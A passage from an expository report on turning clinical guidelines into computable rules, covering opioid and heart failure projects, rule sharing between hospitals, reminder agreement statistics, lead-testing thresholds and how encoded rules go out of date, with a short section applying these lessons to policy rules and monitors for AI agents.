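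Agreement on the rules for stopping opioids rose from 28 to 100 percent. The guideline gave no agreed criteria for when a trial of an opioid had failed, so the revised system always listed stopping as an option and explained how to do it, but left the timing to the clinician. Some of the increase probably came from leaving more of the decision to clinicians.

The figure for the starting-dose rules fell instead, from 93 to 43 percent, largely because of one objection. Some prescriptions combine a short-acting opioid with acetaminophen or an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and a patient who already takes that second drug, perhaps bought without a prescription, could overdose on it. On this point, the guideline said only to assess the patient's current medications. The objection applied to many of the starting-dose rules, and a simple wording change fixed them all.

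The fall is therefore less alarming than it looks. The first round is more concerning than its 93 percent approval rate suggests, because the guideline authors approved those rules without anyone raising this danger. An institution that asks its policy's authors to review the encoded rules only once could miss a similar problem, even if the approval rate is high.

The rounds also measured slightly different things, because only in the second did the authors see the exact wording that clinicians would see. With the larger errors gone, the authors began to ask whether a correct message was important enough to display. For example, the system warned about opioids for patients with any personality disorder, and one author wanted the warning for only a few types. The team limited it to antisocial and borderline personality disorders and settled the remaining points with the authors by telephone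 and email.

### Explicit boundaries

Trafton and colleagues call the limits of what the system can decide its boundaries, and they planned what the system should do at each one. The warning for cancer patients is one example. Another boundary is the patient's current condition, which the clinician has to assess during the visit. If the record contained a worrying diagnosis, the system flagged it and prompted the clinician to check how ill the patient was before deciding whether to change the dose.

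Sometimes the team chose a cautious assumption instead. The veterans' record system did not distinguish allergies from other bad reactions to drugs. ATHENA treated every recorded reaction as an allergy, and the team explained this to clinicians during training. The assumption would sometimes rule out a drug because of a mild side effect, but it kept ATHENA from recommending one the patient was allergic to.

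Other parts of the guideline never became rules about a patient. The team turned the guideline's opioid conversion tables into a calculator, and its advice on assessing pain into a form that could write the answers back to the patient's record. Some passages seemed deliberately vague. The algorithm could not represent that vagueness, so the team could reflect it only by wording the advice carefully.

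Looking back, the team recommended writing the boundaries into the Rules Document at the start, so that guideline authors could review them with the rules. It also recommended asking the authors which messages mattered most, and showing them the messages' exact wording and whether they would appear on the main screen or only after a click.

A British project ran into similar limits with type 2 diabetes. *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge* (Scott, Heigl and colleagues, 2023) describes work with NICE, which issues national clinical guidance in England. One recommendation asks the clinician to discuss and agree on an individual blood sugar target with each patient. The team documented such knowledge but gave the people modelling the decision logic only what a computer could use. It also separated the guideline's terms into those with a known definition that software could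 apply and those that a clinician had to help define. An institution could sort the terms of an agent's policy in the same way before writing any rules.

### The same gaps in a heart failure guideline

The problems in the opioid project also arise with guidelines on other subjects, although Trafton and colleagues suspect that opioids made them worse. Fifteen years earlier, Tierney and colleagues (1995), in *Computerizing Guidelines to Improve Care and Patient Outcomes*, described an attempt to computerise a heart failure guideline. The guideline lacked definitions that the program needed, such as how to grade the severity of symptoms. It also did not account for patients' other illnesses, their other drugs, or the timing of most treatments and follow-up.

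Two of these omissions closely match the opioid project. There, the other illness was cancer, which the encoders had to fit into a guideline about pain, and the other drug was acetaminophen, which patients might already be taking. People who write a guideline for one condition naturally concentrate on it, but software has to deal with everything in the patient's record. Tierney and colleagues concluded that the heart failure guideline would need extensive local "translation".

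### Starting from the workflow

Some teams responded to such problems by improving the formal language. InterMed, a collaboration among groups at Stanford, Harvard and Columbia, developed GLIF. *The InterMed Approach to Sharable Computer-interpretable Guidelines* (Peleg, Boxwala and colleagues, 2004) describes what the collaboration learned. The lessons include considering the viewpoints of different institutions, developing the language in successive versions, and evaluating each stage with methods from cognitive science, such as the filmed encoding sessions by Patel and colleagues. Other lessons concern the architecture and design of such a language and how to make it a standard.

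These lessons are mostly about building a good notation with many partners. They would help when two encoders express the same sentence differently, but the ATHENA team could not have used a better notation to find out what was causing a patient's pain.

The SAGE project changed the order of the work instead. *Modeling guidelines for integration into clinical workflow* describes a four-step method. The team first identifies the situations in which clinicians would use the guideline. It then extracts and clarifies only the knowledge relevant to those situations, defines the data and vocabulary, and encodes the result.

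For the blood pressure rule, a SAGE team would begin with a nurse checking in a patient at a clinic, which settles what triggers the reminder and who should see it. An encoder who transcribes the guideline from first page to last would have to invent both later.

A drawback of this method is that the program omits anything in the guideline that doesn't fit one of the chosen situations. The blood pressure rule would miss patients who don't come to the clinic unless somebody had thought to include them. A team that works this way therefore needs to record what it left out and why.

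Scott and colleagues started with the technology and reached a similar position. At a first workshop in November 2022, they tried to express parts of the diabetes guideline in Clinical Quality Language and a notation for business processes, but produced only fragments. They found that NICE's diagram of the treatment choices showed how a clinician might think through the problem but did not fully specify the process. The team then set executable code aside and listed the situations in which clinicians would use the guideline. They chose one, the first prescription of a diabetes drug, and used a World Health Organization template to describe the people, data and decisions involved.

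### Writing the text and the code together

Most of these teams received a finished guideline, so when they found a gap they could only fill it, work around it or ask the authors. An increasingly popular remedy is to write the text and the executable version together, while the authors can still change both.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has developed the idea furthest, in an initiative begun in 2018. Michaels (2023), in *Adapting Clinical Guidelines for the Digital Age*, compares the usual process to the telephone game, in which a message changes as each player whispers it to the next. Guideline authors publish a text, software companies translate it into decision support, and hospitals and clinics fit the software into their own work. The United States has more than 500 vendors of electronic health records, over 6,000 hospitals and over 136,000 outpatient practices.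 Each could make its own translation, although nobody has counted how many do.

The initiative brought together guideline authors, software developers, clinicians, patients and others, and designed a 12-phase process. A joint group agrees on the scope, then drafts the written and computable guidelines side by side and tries out parts of them early. Outside experts and the public review the text while the team validates the code. Later phases cover local use, monitoring and updates.

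In the blood pressure example, an engineer drafting the rule alongside the panel might ask whether a reading the patient took at home counts. The panel could answer in the published sentence, so every hospital would start from the same answer.

A group working in parallel can also test the guideline's scope before publication. HL7 suggests running definitions of the relevant patients on real health records while the authors are still writing. Such a test could have shown how many people with chronic pain the cancer exclusion removed, and someone might then have asked whether the panel wanted that. Under a development draft of HL7's standard, the authors, engineers and local implementers resolve questions together, and a test result can reopen an earlier decision.

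Joint authoring cannot remove every gap. If a sentence is vague because the evidence is thin, an engineer's question won't supply the evidence, but it makes the panel choose between giving a number, marking a boundary and leaving the matter to each clinician. Michaels acknowledges that some recommendations may not suit translation, that some organisations lack the resources or technical expertise, and that hospitals can still introduce mistakes when they install the result.

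### Early results of joint authoring

The best-known example is a guideline that the American College of Emergency Physicians and several partners built during the COVID-19 pandemic to help emergency doctors decide which patients to admit and which to send home. HL7's *Methodology Example* presents it as a case of the integrated process. The partners' March 2021 press release on PR Newswire gives the development time as 10 weeks.

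In Nashville Medical News' *EvidenceCare and the American College of Emergency Physicians Launch COVID-19 Severity Classification*, a doctor involved in the project says one team built the executable version while another was still gathering the evidence. The doctor also claims that they made interoperability advances in four months that would traditionally take four years. This is a participant's estimate, with no comparison project to support it. The urgency of the pandemic may have sped up the work regardless of the team's process.

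Shero, Ammary-Risch and colleagues (2023) report in *Creating implementable clinical practice guidelines* that the developers of the 2020 US asthma guideline update used parts of the CDC approach, with informatics specialists and guideline developers working together on computable versions of the drug recommendations. Even so, the need for more specific wording became clear only after publication, partly from questions at conferences and partly while people were preparing the decision support. This supports the CDC's diagnosis, since encoding exposed gaps that a panel concerned with usability had missed, but it doesn't show that full joint authoring would have closed them.

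Shero and colleagues also report that people downloaded the update 53,048 times in about a year and a half, but they rightly do not treat downloads as evidence that clinicians used the recommendations.

*Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* reports similar findings from interviews with 38 people involved in writing or using guidelines. They traced several problems in practice to how groups develop guidelines. These included unclear instructions on how to apply a recommendation and too little testing or feedback.

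The approach is becoming part of the field's standard methods. *Development of computable guidelines* (2025) extends a widely used checklist for guideline developers to computable guidelines. Evidence that the approach works is still limited. Matson-Koffman, Robinson and colleagues (2023) reported in *An Integrated Process for Co-Developing and Implementing Written and Computable Clinical Practice Guidelines* that pilot tests of the approach's effect on speed, uptake and health were still under way. Michaels wrote in the same year that more projects were needed to find out how well it works.

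### What builders leave out

Nearly all of these accounts come from people who built the systems or promoted the method. Michaels, for instance, works at the CDC and co-wrote the asthma report. The three guideline authors who reviewed ATHENA's rules also co-wrote the paper that describes their approval. They were the right people to judge what the guideline meant, but an outside group might have judged the finished system more harshly.

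Teams that abandon a project rarely publish an account of it. If nine teams gave up in the first few months and a tenth finished and wrote a paper, a reader would see one success in one attempt. Scott and colleagues are a partial exception because they describe their retreat from executable code. They were unfunded volunteers, so their difficulties may have been due as much to limited resources as to the guideline.

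Selective publication matters less for evidence that a fault exists. One patient with cancer and arthritis is enough to prove that the exclusion was wrong. But published projects cannot show how common such faults are, or what share of attempts fail. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies*, a 2023 review, found very little practical use of the formal guideline languages, which someone who read only the builders' reports might not expect.

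The reports also lack comparisons. No second team encoded the opioid guideline without its authors' help, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the authors and how much from the team's own testing. The count of thirty meetings doesn't show how many hours or how much money the process took, and an institution deciding whether to copy it would want to know both.

Approval does not guarantee better care, either. In *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts*, Shivers, Amlung and colleagues (2021), who worked on turning World Health Organization recommendations into computable form, call for clinical validation before any real use. Tierney, Overhage and colleagues later tested computerised advice on heart disease and reported in *Effects of computerized guidelines for managing heart disease in primary care* that it improved neither doctors' adherence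 to guidelines nor patients' outcomes.

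## Tests of moving rules between institutions

The opioid guideline's developers could confirm that ATHENA's rules matched their intent, but the rules also had to fit the veterans' record system. Another health system could agree with every rule and still find that none worked on its own records. Researchers have therefore experimented with sharing rules between hospitals, run shared and local versions of a rule on the same patients, and compared the local policies that a shared rule would have to accommodate.

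### Columbia-Presbyterian and LDS Hospital

*Sharing MLM's* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) reported an experiment in sharing Arden modules between Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York and LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. Conditions were favourable because LDS had helped design the Arden Syntax, and its HELP system was one of the models for the language.

Even so, LDS could not just load a module and run it. Pryor (1994), in *The Use of Medical Logic Modules at LDS Hospital*, explains that the hospital had written more than 1,000 modules in its own earlier languages and was still waiting for a finished Arden compiler. Pryor also notes that the database queries and the delivery of the alert in any Arden module depend on the site.

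A module from another hospital can supply the text of a warning, but LDS has to decide who receives it and how persistently to repeat it. These delivery decisions are easy to overlook because the text looks the same everywhere. The LDS system wrote each alert to the patient's record and to a special file, with a tag for the person or place to notify. If nobody acknowledged the alert within 15 minutes, a link to the nurses' beepers repeated the notification and kept trying for up to two hours.

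The test involved only two hospitals, and the people running it knew the language unusually well. Hospitals without that expertise would probably find sharing rules harder.

### The curly braces problem

The queries are the part that became famous. In one of Pryor's examples, a module fetches a patient's most recent blood level of digoxin, a heart drug, going back no more than three months. The part in braces is:

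```
{digoxin WHICH IS 17.1.8.1.1}
```

The rest of the line is standard Arden, but 17.1.8.1.1 is an entry in LDS Hospital's data dictionary and has no meaning elsewhere. To import the module, a programmer has to find out what the number refers to, look for the nearest equivalent in the local database, and write a new query for it.

Sometimes the braces also contain part of the logic. LDS could add the words "SOURCE buffer" to make a query search only newly arrived data in the computer's memory. This was meant to save time, but it also determined which results the rule could use. A programmer who replaced the query with an ordinary database search would have changed the rule's behavior without editing its logic slot.

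Jenders and colleagues break the problem into three parts: hospitals lack a common data model, write queries differently, and use different codes for the same clinical facts. Solving one part can leave the others unsolved.

The university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, made the queries much easier to write, but they were still specific to that hospital. *Mapping the Entire Record* (Kraus, Toddenroth and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that gives every module a copy of the patient's record, with all the measurements any module might need. The copy has the same sections as the tabs on the clinicians' screens, so a module's author can find bilirubin, for example, under "laboratory". At the time, the copy held 22 series of measurements in five sections. The hospital had used the system in routine care for more than two years, and many clinicians understood the modules' references to the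 data without training. But another hospital's screens have different tabs, so a module that uses these references would still need changes there.

### What a common data format can fix

In December 2023, HL7 published version 3.0 of the Arden Syntax for trial use. It replaces the local queries with standard requests for FHIR data. Grob, Hauptfeld and Adlassnig write in *Modernizing Clinical Decision Support* that this finally addresses the curly braces problem. They work on a commercial product that uses the new version, and their paper announces a demonstration of it but reports no test of a module at a second hospital.

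FHIR handles the first two of the three parts that Jenders and colleagues list well, because it defines a common structure for data and a common way to request them. Many record systems are older than FHIR, however, and *FHIR Data Mapping Quality Assessment* notes that they often need a translation layer to exchange data with systems that use it. The hospital then maps its data once for all its rules, which saves work, but a mistake in the mapping can affect every rule that uses the data.

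Codes remain a problem even when both sides use FHIR. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* describes a team that wrote its rules in FHIR and Clinical Quality Language from the beginning. To let clinicians accept a recommended test or drug with one click, the team had to add codes specific to one record system. It also had to change the logic, because FHIR allows software to attach a drug's code to a prescription in more than one way, and the original rule didn't recognise the way this record system did it for certain injections.

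Different software can also evaluate the same rule differently. *A Generic Transformation Approach for Complex Laboratory Data* reports running one validation rule on the same laboratory reports in four FHIR implementations. Two returned "true", which the paper considers correct, and two returned "false". Better codes or wording would not have helped, because the rule and the data were identical.

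Results can still be good when a project chooses its data carefully. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language* cites a test by Brandt and colleagues at three sites. At two of them, the shared logic made no errors. At the third, 95 percent of the cases it selected were correct, but it found only 84 percent of the cases it should have. A team that tested only at the other two sites would not have discovered these errors.

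### Two versions of eleven reminders

Jenders and colleagues suggest that a hospital can avoid the braces by sending its data to a central service that runs the rules and returns the advice, so the hospital has no code to import. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* (Dixon, Simonaitis and colleagues, 2014) compared such a service with local rules in Indianapolis.

The service ran at Partners HealthCare in Boston for a consortium of institutions. Whenever a patient arrived to see one of three participating doctors, the Indianapolis system assembled a summary of the patient's record in standard codes and sent it to Boston. The service applied 11 rules about preventive care and long-term illness, most of them for patients with diabetes, and sent back any reminders. Dixon and colleagues later ran the Regenstrief Institute's own versions of the 11 rules, written in CARE, on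 the data available at each of those visits.

Over three months and 405 visits, the shared rules produced 965 reminders and the local ones 889. Only 688 reminders appeared in both sets, while 277 came from the shared rules alone and 201 from the local rules alone.

The simplest of the 11 rules caused the most trouble. It recommended a blood pressure check for any patient with no reading in the past 12 months, just like the example used earlier to explain encoding. The two versions gave these results:

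| | Local rule fired | Local rule did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared rule fired** | 84 visits | 127 visits |
| **Shared rule did not fire** | 9 visits | 185 visits |

They agreed on 84 + 185 = 269 of the 405 visits, an observed agreement of 0.66. Some of this would happen by chance. The shared rule fired on 52.1 percent of visits and the local rule on 23.0 percent, so two unrelated rules that fired this often would agree on nearly half of the visits. Kappa corrects for this:

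```
agreement by chance = 0.521 × 0.230 + 0.479 × 0.770 = 0.489
kappa               = (0.664 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.34
adjusted kappa      = 2 × 0.664 − 1                 = 0.33
```

The adjusted version, which Dixon and colleagues prefer, sets chance agreement at one half regardless of how often each rule fires. Both versions give a low score here.

The disagreement was also lopsided, with 127 visits on one side and 9 on the other. Dixon and colleagues traced it to a mismatch between codes. LOINC, a standard list of codes for laboratory tests and measurements, has one code for systolic blood pressure and another for systolic blood pressure while sitting. The shared rule included only the general code, but the clinics in Indianapolis stored their readings under the sitting code. The service therefore ignored a valid reading in a valid record and sent the doctor an alert that the patient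 was overdue.

Both codes were standard and the logic was right, so nothing in this process would have produced an error message. The consortium later extended the list of codes that the service accepted. Dixon and colleagues do not report how many of the 127 extra reminders came from this cause, but the blood pressure rule accounted for nearly half of the reminders that only the shared service produced.

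### High agreement on silence

Most of the other rules seemed to do much better, and seven of the 11 had "almost perfect" agreement by the adjusted kappa. But most rules don't apply to most patients, so two versions can agree on hundreds of visits because neither fires. The last column of the table therefore counts only the visits on which at least one version fired, and gives the share on which both did.

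| Reminder | Both fired | Only shared | Only local | Observed agreement | Both fired, as a share of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye exam due | 204 | 12 | 8 | 0.95 | 91% |
| Foot exam due | 140 | 27 | 7 | 0.92 | 80% |
| Blood sugar test overdue | 85 | 20 | 7 | 0.93 | 76% |
| Blood pressure check due | 84 | 127 | 9 | 0.66 | 38% |
| Heart disease, consider antiplatelet drug | 35 | 8 | 72 | 0.80 | 30% |
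| Last blood sugar result high, repeat test | 4 | 4 | 15 | 0.95 | 17% |
| Kidney disease, consider ACE inhibitor | 12 | 34 | 44 | 0.81 | 13% |
| Heart disease, consider antiplatelet drug despite possible contraindications | 2 | 29 | 2 | 0.92 | 6% |

The last row is reminder 11 in the study's results, which concerns patients with coronary artery disease who might benefit from a drug such as aspirin but may also have a reason to avoid it. The two versions agreed on 374 of 405 visits, or 92 percent, but on 372 of those visits neither fired. At least one version fired on 33 visits, and both fired on only two of them.

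The ordinary kappa for this reminder is 0.10, close to chance agreement, while the adjusted kappa is 0.85. Dixon and colleagues argue that the adjusted figure gives a more accurate impression when a reminder is rare. That is reasonable for measuring how often the two systems treat a visit the same way, but the figure is misleading for a hospital that wants to replace its local rule, because its doctors would see an almost entirely different set of reminders.

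The two rows on antiplatelet drugs may partly describe the same patients. The shared service recognised more contraindications than the local system, including cerebral haemorrhage and enlarged veins in the oesophagus. For a patient with one of these, the shared service would send the reminder with the warning and the local system would send the plain recommendation, so the patient would count as a disagreement in both rows. The pattern of 29 visits on one side and 72 on the other fits this explanation, but the published counts cannot confirm it.

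Comparing the versions doesn't show which one is right, and nobody in this study judged each reminder against the patient's needs. The study also covered only eleven simple rules and three doctors, so it cannot show how a large set of complicated rules would fare. Dixon and colleagues expect that greater complexity may cause more disagreement.

### Fifty-four sources of guidance on lead

Michel, Erinoff and Tsou (2020), in *More Guidelines than states*, studied a subject on which institutions want different things, unlike the two in the blood pressure case. They collected US guidance on testing children for lead and treating those with high levels, to find out whether one shared set of rules could serve the whole country. They found guidance from 47 states, the District of Columbia, two cities and four national bodies, for a total of 54 sources.

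The sources disagreed on what counts as a high blood lead level. In 2012, the CDC lowered its threshold from 10 to 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Of the 48 state-level sources, 37 used 5, ten used 10, and New Hampshire used 3. New York City used 5 while New York State used 10, so a child with a result of 7 had an elevated level in Manhattan but not in Albany. States that received CDC money for their lead programmes were no more likely than others to use the CDC's definition.

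Recommendations for follow-up varied even more. Michel and colleagues counted 17 different actions, such as testing for iron deficiency or referring the family to a social worker. Sources included between five and six of these on average, and no action appeared in every source. Thirty-three sources mentioned a home inspection, but their thresholds for it ranged from 5 to 20. Eighteen of those sources would call for an inspection or suggest considering one for a child with a result of 12, and the other 15 would require a higher result.

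The strength of a recommendation could also depend on the result. According to one source, doctors should consider an abdominal X-ray at 15 micrograms and should get one at 45. An encoder needs two rules for this, because a program that used only the lower threshold would turn the suggestion into an instruction.

Michel and colleagues nevertheless judged most of the recommendations clear enough to encode. The rules depended on just five facts, which electronic records usually contain: the child's age, insurance type and earlier lead results, and the state and postal code of the doctor's office. A shared rule could therefore keep the logic fixed and look up the local threshold. In Datalog:

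```
Elevated(c) :- LeadLevel(c, x), Office(c, place),
               Threshold(place, t), x >= t.

Threshold(new_hampshire, 3).
Threshold(new_york_city, 5).
Threshold(new_york_state, 10).
```

A state that changes its threshold then has to update only one line. Some details would still need local work, because ten recommendations required information such as the fax number of a local service, and two did not make clear whether the doctor or the health department should act.

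Guidelines on lead are unusually easy to encode because so much in them depends on one laboratory number. Michel and colleagues also assessed only whether the rules could be encoded, and did not run a shared version in several states. Their result shows that rules can vary between institutions without being hard to encode, but not that a guideline such as the one on opioids, which includes questions about pain and daily functioning, would be as easy to adapt.

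### Telling data from policy

To tell the two kinds of difference apart, suppose that both institutions had the same complete and correctly coded record for a patient. If their rules would still give different results, the disagreement is about policy. Otherwise, the original disagreement was about data.

The blood pressure reminders count as a data problem under this test, since both rules would find the reading. The case of the child with a lead level of 7 is a policy problem, because everybody agrees on the number. Several other disagreements in Indianapolis were also about policy. Unlike the shared rules, the local rules counted diabetes that occurred only during pregnancy. The local rule for eye exams excluded blind patients, but the shared rule did not. The shared version of one kidney disease rule accepted only laboratory results from the past 12 months, while the local version accepted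 results of any age.

Some cases involve both a data problem and a difference in policy. The shared service recommended aspirin for a young man who did not have heart disease. He had received treatment for chest pain from a gunshot wound, but his record contained the code for angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The shared rule treated angina as sufficient evidence of coronary disease, and the local rule didn't.

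The distinction determines who may fix the problem. A terminologist can add a missing blood pressure code without asking anyone to change their mind, but an engineer who changed New York State's threshold from 10 to 5 to match the city's would be making public health policy. A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and defend a faulty mapping as local practice.

Local differences can have good reasons even when everyone accepts the same evidence. *Adaptation of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, by Groot, Hommersom and Lucas, describes how a children's intensive care unit in Jakarta adapted American advice on preventing infections. With limited resources, the staff checked sterilisation indirectly by monitoring its time and temperature. In another project, a team moved a heart failure guideline from hospital wards to outpatient clinics and left out about a third of the recommendations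 because the setting was different. The team also had a data problem because some of the guideline's terms corresponded to several separate entries in the clinic's records.

Dixon and colleagues recommend treating some local variations as improvements to the shared rule. The exclusion for blind patients is a good candidate, because no clinic is likely to want the reminder for them. A threshold that reflects a local budget should probably stay local. *Ontologies Applied in Clinical Decision Support System Rules*, a systematic review, found that institutions had still not managed to reuse and share rules, and that even papers about rule-editing tools seldom focused on customisation.

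### When agents have different tools

An agent's set of tools is the counterpart of a hospital's database. Each tool has a schema that lists its name and the arguments it accepts. Two companies can give their agents the same job but tools with very different schemas. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, sets a common format for tool descriptions, but whoever builds a tool still chooses its name and arguments. In this respect, the protocol resembles FHIR without standard medical codes.

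Consider the earlier policy that a supervisor must approve refunds above $200. One shop's agent has a tool called "issue_refund", with an amount in dollars. A second shop's tool has the same name but takes the amount in cents. A third shop has no refund tool, and its agent pays refunds through a general tool called "update_order". The rule from the first shop would behave differently in each:

| Shop | A $50 refund without approval | A $500 refund without approval |
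|---|---|---|
| Amount in dollars | Allowed | Blocked |
| Amount in cents | Blocked, because 5,000 is more than 200 | Blocked |
| General "update_order" tool | Allowed | Allowed, because the rule never applies |

The second shop would notice quickly, because customers would complain about blocked refunds. The third might not notice until somebody audited the accounts. A rule that forbids an action has to detect the action first, so a mismatch can disable the rule silently. Failed data binding had the opposite effect in Indianapolis, where the blood pressure rule was triggered by the absence of a fact and therefore fired too often.

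Checking a rule against the tool's schema catches some of these faults. The compiler in AgentGuardUtil, for example, validates the arguments of any action a rule requires. Such a check would reject a rule that used an argument the tool lacks but would accept a number in the wrong unit. An institution that imports a rule therefore also needs test cases from its own system, including actions the rule must block.

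It could also repeat the Indianapolis comparison by running the imported rule and a local version on a log of past tool calls. The choice of measure would matter even more than it did for the reminders, because forbidden actions are usually rare. If each version blocked 20 of 10,000 calls but never the same one, the two would still agree on 99.6 percent of calls.

Replaying a log doesn't show how an agent would have reacted if the monitor had blocked a call. The agent might have asked for approval, tried another tool or given up, so the calls that follow in the log might never have happened. The clinical study largely avoided this problem because Dixon and colleagues could judge each visit separately. For agents, the comparison is most reliable up to the first call in each session on which the two versions disagree. To compare what happens afterwards, the institution would have to run the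 agent again under each version.

### Developer rules and operator rules

Agent policies also come in layers. A model's developer sets rules for every use of the model, and the operator, the company that deploys it in a product, adds its own. Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict or adjust the model's default behaviour within limits that Anthropic sets. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules at the top.

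Guidance on lead and rules for AI agents both come in layers. A state could ignore the CDC's threshold, but an operator is not supposed to override a developer's fixed rules. An encoder still has to specify how an agent's layers of rules combine, even though this difference makes the agent case look simpler. The right method depends on the type of rule.

Prohibitions are the easiest rules to combine. If one layer forbids refunds above $200 and another forbids those above $100, a monitor can enforce both by blocking any refund above $100. FORGE works this way, since a denial always overrides a permission.

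Duties can conflict with prohibitions. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the operator has instructed. Suppose an operator's monitor blocks every outgoing message that isn't about billing. If a customer writes that they have taken an overdose, the monitor would block the safety message that the developer requires. Applying the strictest rule gives the wrong result here, so the operator's rule needs an explicit exception for these emergencies.

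Defaults need different treatment again, because an operator may switch them off. If a developer's default forbids bulk email but allows operators to permit it, an operator's permission would have no effect in a system where denials always win. The encoder has to write the exception into the prohibition:

```
Deny(a) :- BulkEmail(a), Operator(a, o), not AllowsBulkEmail(o).
```

The lead rule shows how easily code can settle such a question by accident. If a clinic in Manhattan counts as being in both New York City and New York State, both thresholds apply, and the program labels a result elevated if it reaches either one. The lower threshold therefore determines the result, although nobody wrote a rule saying it should. This happens to match the city's policy, but if a city had deliberately chosen a higher threshold than its state, the same code would still apply the state's lower one.

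Each combination of settings is in effect a separate policy. Ten independent on/off switches give operators 1,024 combinations, and a rule that works under the default settings may conflict with another rule once an operator changes a setting. Operators therefore need to test the combination they use, even if the developer has validated every rule in it.

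## What happens to encoded rules over the years

An encoded rule can pass every test on the day it goes live and be wrong five years later, although nobody has touched it. The evidence behind the rule, the guideline text and the hospital's software all change, at different times. For the rule "check blood pressure if none is recorded in 12 months", a new trial may show that six months would be better, the guideline panel may publish a new interval, or the hospital may give blood pressure readings a new code. None of these events alters the encoded rule, so somebody has to notice each one and respond.

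### How fast guidelines go out of date

The usual advice to review a guideline every three years comes from Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*. They took 17 guidelines from a US federal agency, searched for newer evidence, and asked members of the original panels what had changed. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not decide about one. From these results, they estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years, and one in ten after 3.6 years.

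Many guidelines go ten years or more without an update. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (2024), a search for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients, excluded more documents for this reason than for any other.

A whole guideline is a coarse unit for deciding what needs updating. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives the example of a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations, some of which may be invalid while others remain current, and raises the question of how many must be invalid before the whole document needs updating. The question matters less in software, because each recommendation can be a separate rule with its own expiry date.

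NICE has measured how long individual recommendations last. During the pandemic it maintained 26 living guidelines on COVID-19, searching for new evidence every week and updating single recommendations as needed. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 recommendations and found a median life of 739 days. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments. Earlier NICE guidelines had lasted a median of 60 months.

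COVID-19 was an unusually fast-moving subject, and the count includes recommendations that NICE withdrew, so these lifespans don't only reflect how quickly evidence changed. Still, the difference between drugs and other treatments suggests that some rules need checking far more often than others.

NICE also made 163 minor updates, such as rewording a sentence for clarity, often after feedback from users. The recommendations it updated had been in place for a median of 100 days. Such an update may still be major for an encoder, because a clarified sentence can show that the existing code follows the wrong reading.

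### From new evidence to a new rule

Writing a guideline traditionally takes 18 to 24 months, according to *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives this figure as background and did not measure it. Translating the text into decision support by hand then takes further months.

These delays add up. Suppose a panel publishes the blood pressure rule in January 2020, and a trial in January 2021 shows that the interval should be six months. The panel reviews its guideline in January 2023, after three years, and publishes the new text in January 2025. A hospital needs six more months to encode and install it. By then, the software will have run the old rule without malfunctioning for four and a half years after the trial.

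Living guidelines shorten the middle part of this delay. NICE published its COVID-19 updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them. Encoding then becomes the bottleneck. If a hospital took six months to install each new version, a drug recommendation that lasted the median 335 days would have less than half that time left when its rule went live.

Fox, Khan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* that a first version can be written quickly. They encoded March 2020 guidance on COVID-19 in PROforma in about three weeks. When they published their account in July, they had not yet completed or clinically validated the model, and the guidance had changed so much that the model was already out of date. They reused its diagnostic decision logic unchanged in a later pathway for general practitioners, but had to replace one decision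 about escalating care with three. Connecting a related system to a hospital's records was much harder than writing the rules.

Several research groups have tried to automate parts of this work. Altammami and colleagues reviewed 47 studies from 2001 to 2025 and sorted them by task: finding evidence, extracting information from text, encoding it, and judging the quality of evidence or guidelines. More than half dealt with encoding. No study demonstrated a validated pipeline that joined all four tasks in a working guideline programme, and none evaluated any automated component within such a programme.

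The review covers only English-language studies from two databases and leaves out preprints, so it may have missed some projects. Its cut-off also excludes the 2026 experiments in which newer language models encoded cancer guidelines. However, those experiments tested translation and did not test keeping a guideline's rules up to date over several revisions.

DELT/A, an older system described in the review, links each piece of formal logic to the guideline passage it came from. These links would help with revisions, whoever does the encoding. When a new version of the guideline appears, the encoder can keep the logic for unchanged passages and redo only the rest. The encoder still has to look for indirect effects. If a panel changes its definition of "high risk" on page 3, a rule on page 40 may need new code even though its wording hasn't changed.

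### An alert that lost its drug code

Software changes can break an encoded rule even when the evidence and the guideline text stay the same. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced several such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can damage the thyroid gland. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year. An alert therefore suggested a test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no test result from the past year. In simplified Datalog:

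```
Remind(p) :- OnDrugForAYear(p, 40), not RecentThyroidTest(p).
```

The number 40 was the record system's internal code for amiodarone. In November 2009, the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

The new drug code had no visible effect at first. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them for a year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

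Wright discovered the failure by chance in February 2013, more than three years after the change. He was demonstrating the record system for a study that compared products and chose this alert as an example, but it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital's staff found the cause and corrected the rule the next day.

The team estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a statistical model to the periods when the alert worked, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the malfunction, but the system produced 23,519, so about 9,774, or 29 percent, were missing. The number of affected patients is smaller because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The study did not measure whether anyone came to harm.

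A reviewer who compared the rule with the hospital's policy during those three years would have found nothing wrong, because the drug, the interval and the test were all correct. The fault was in the data binding, which had been right when the encoder wrote it.

### Stray edits, forgotten switches and new products

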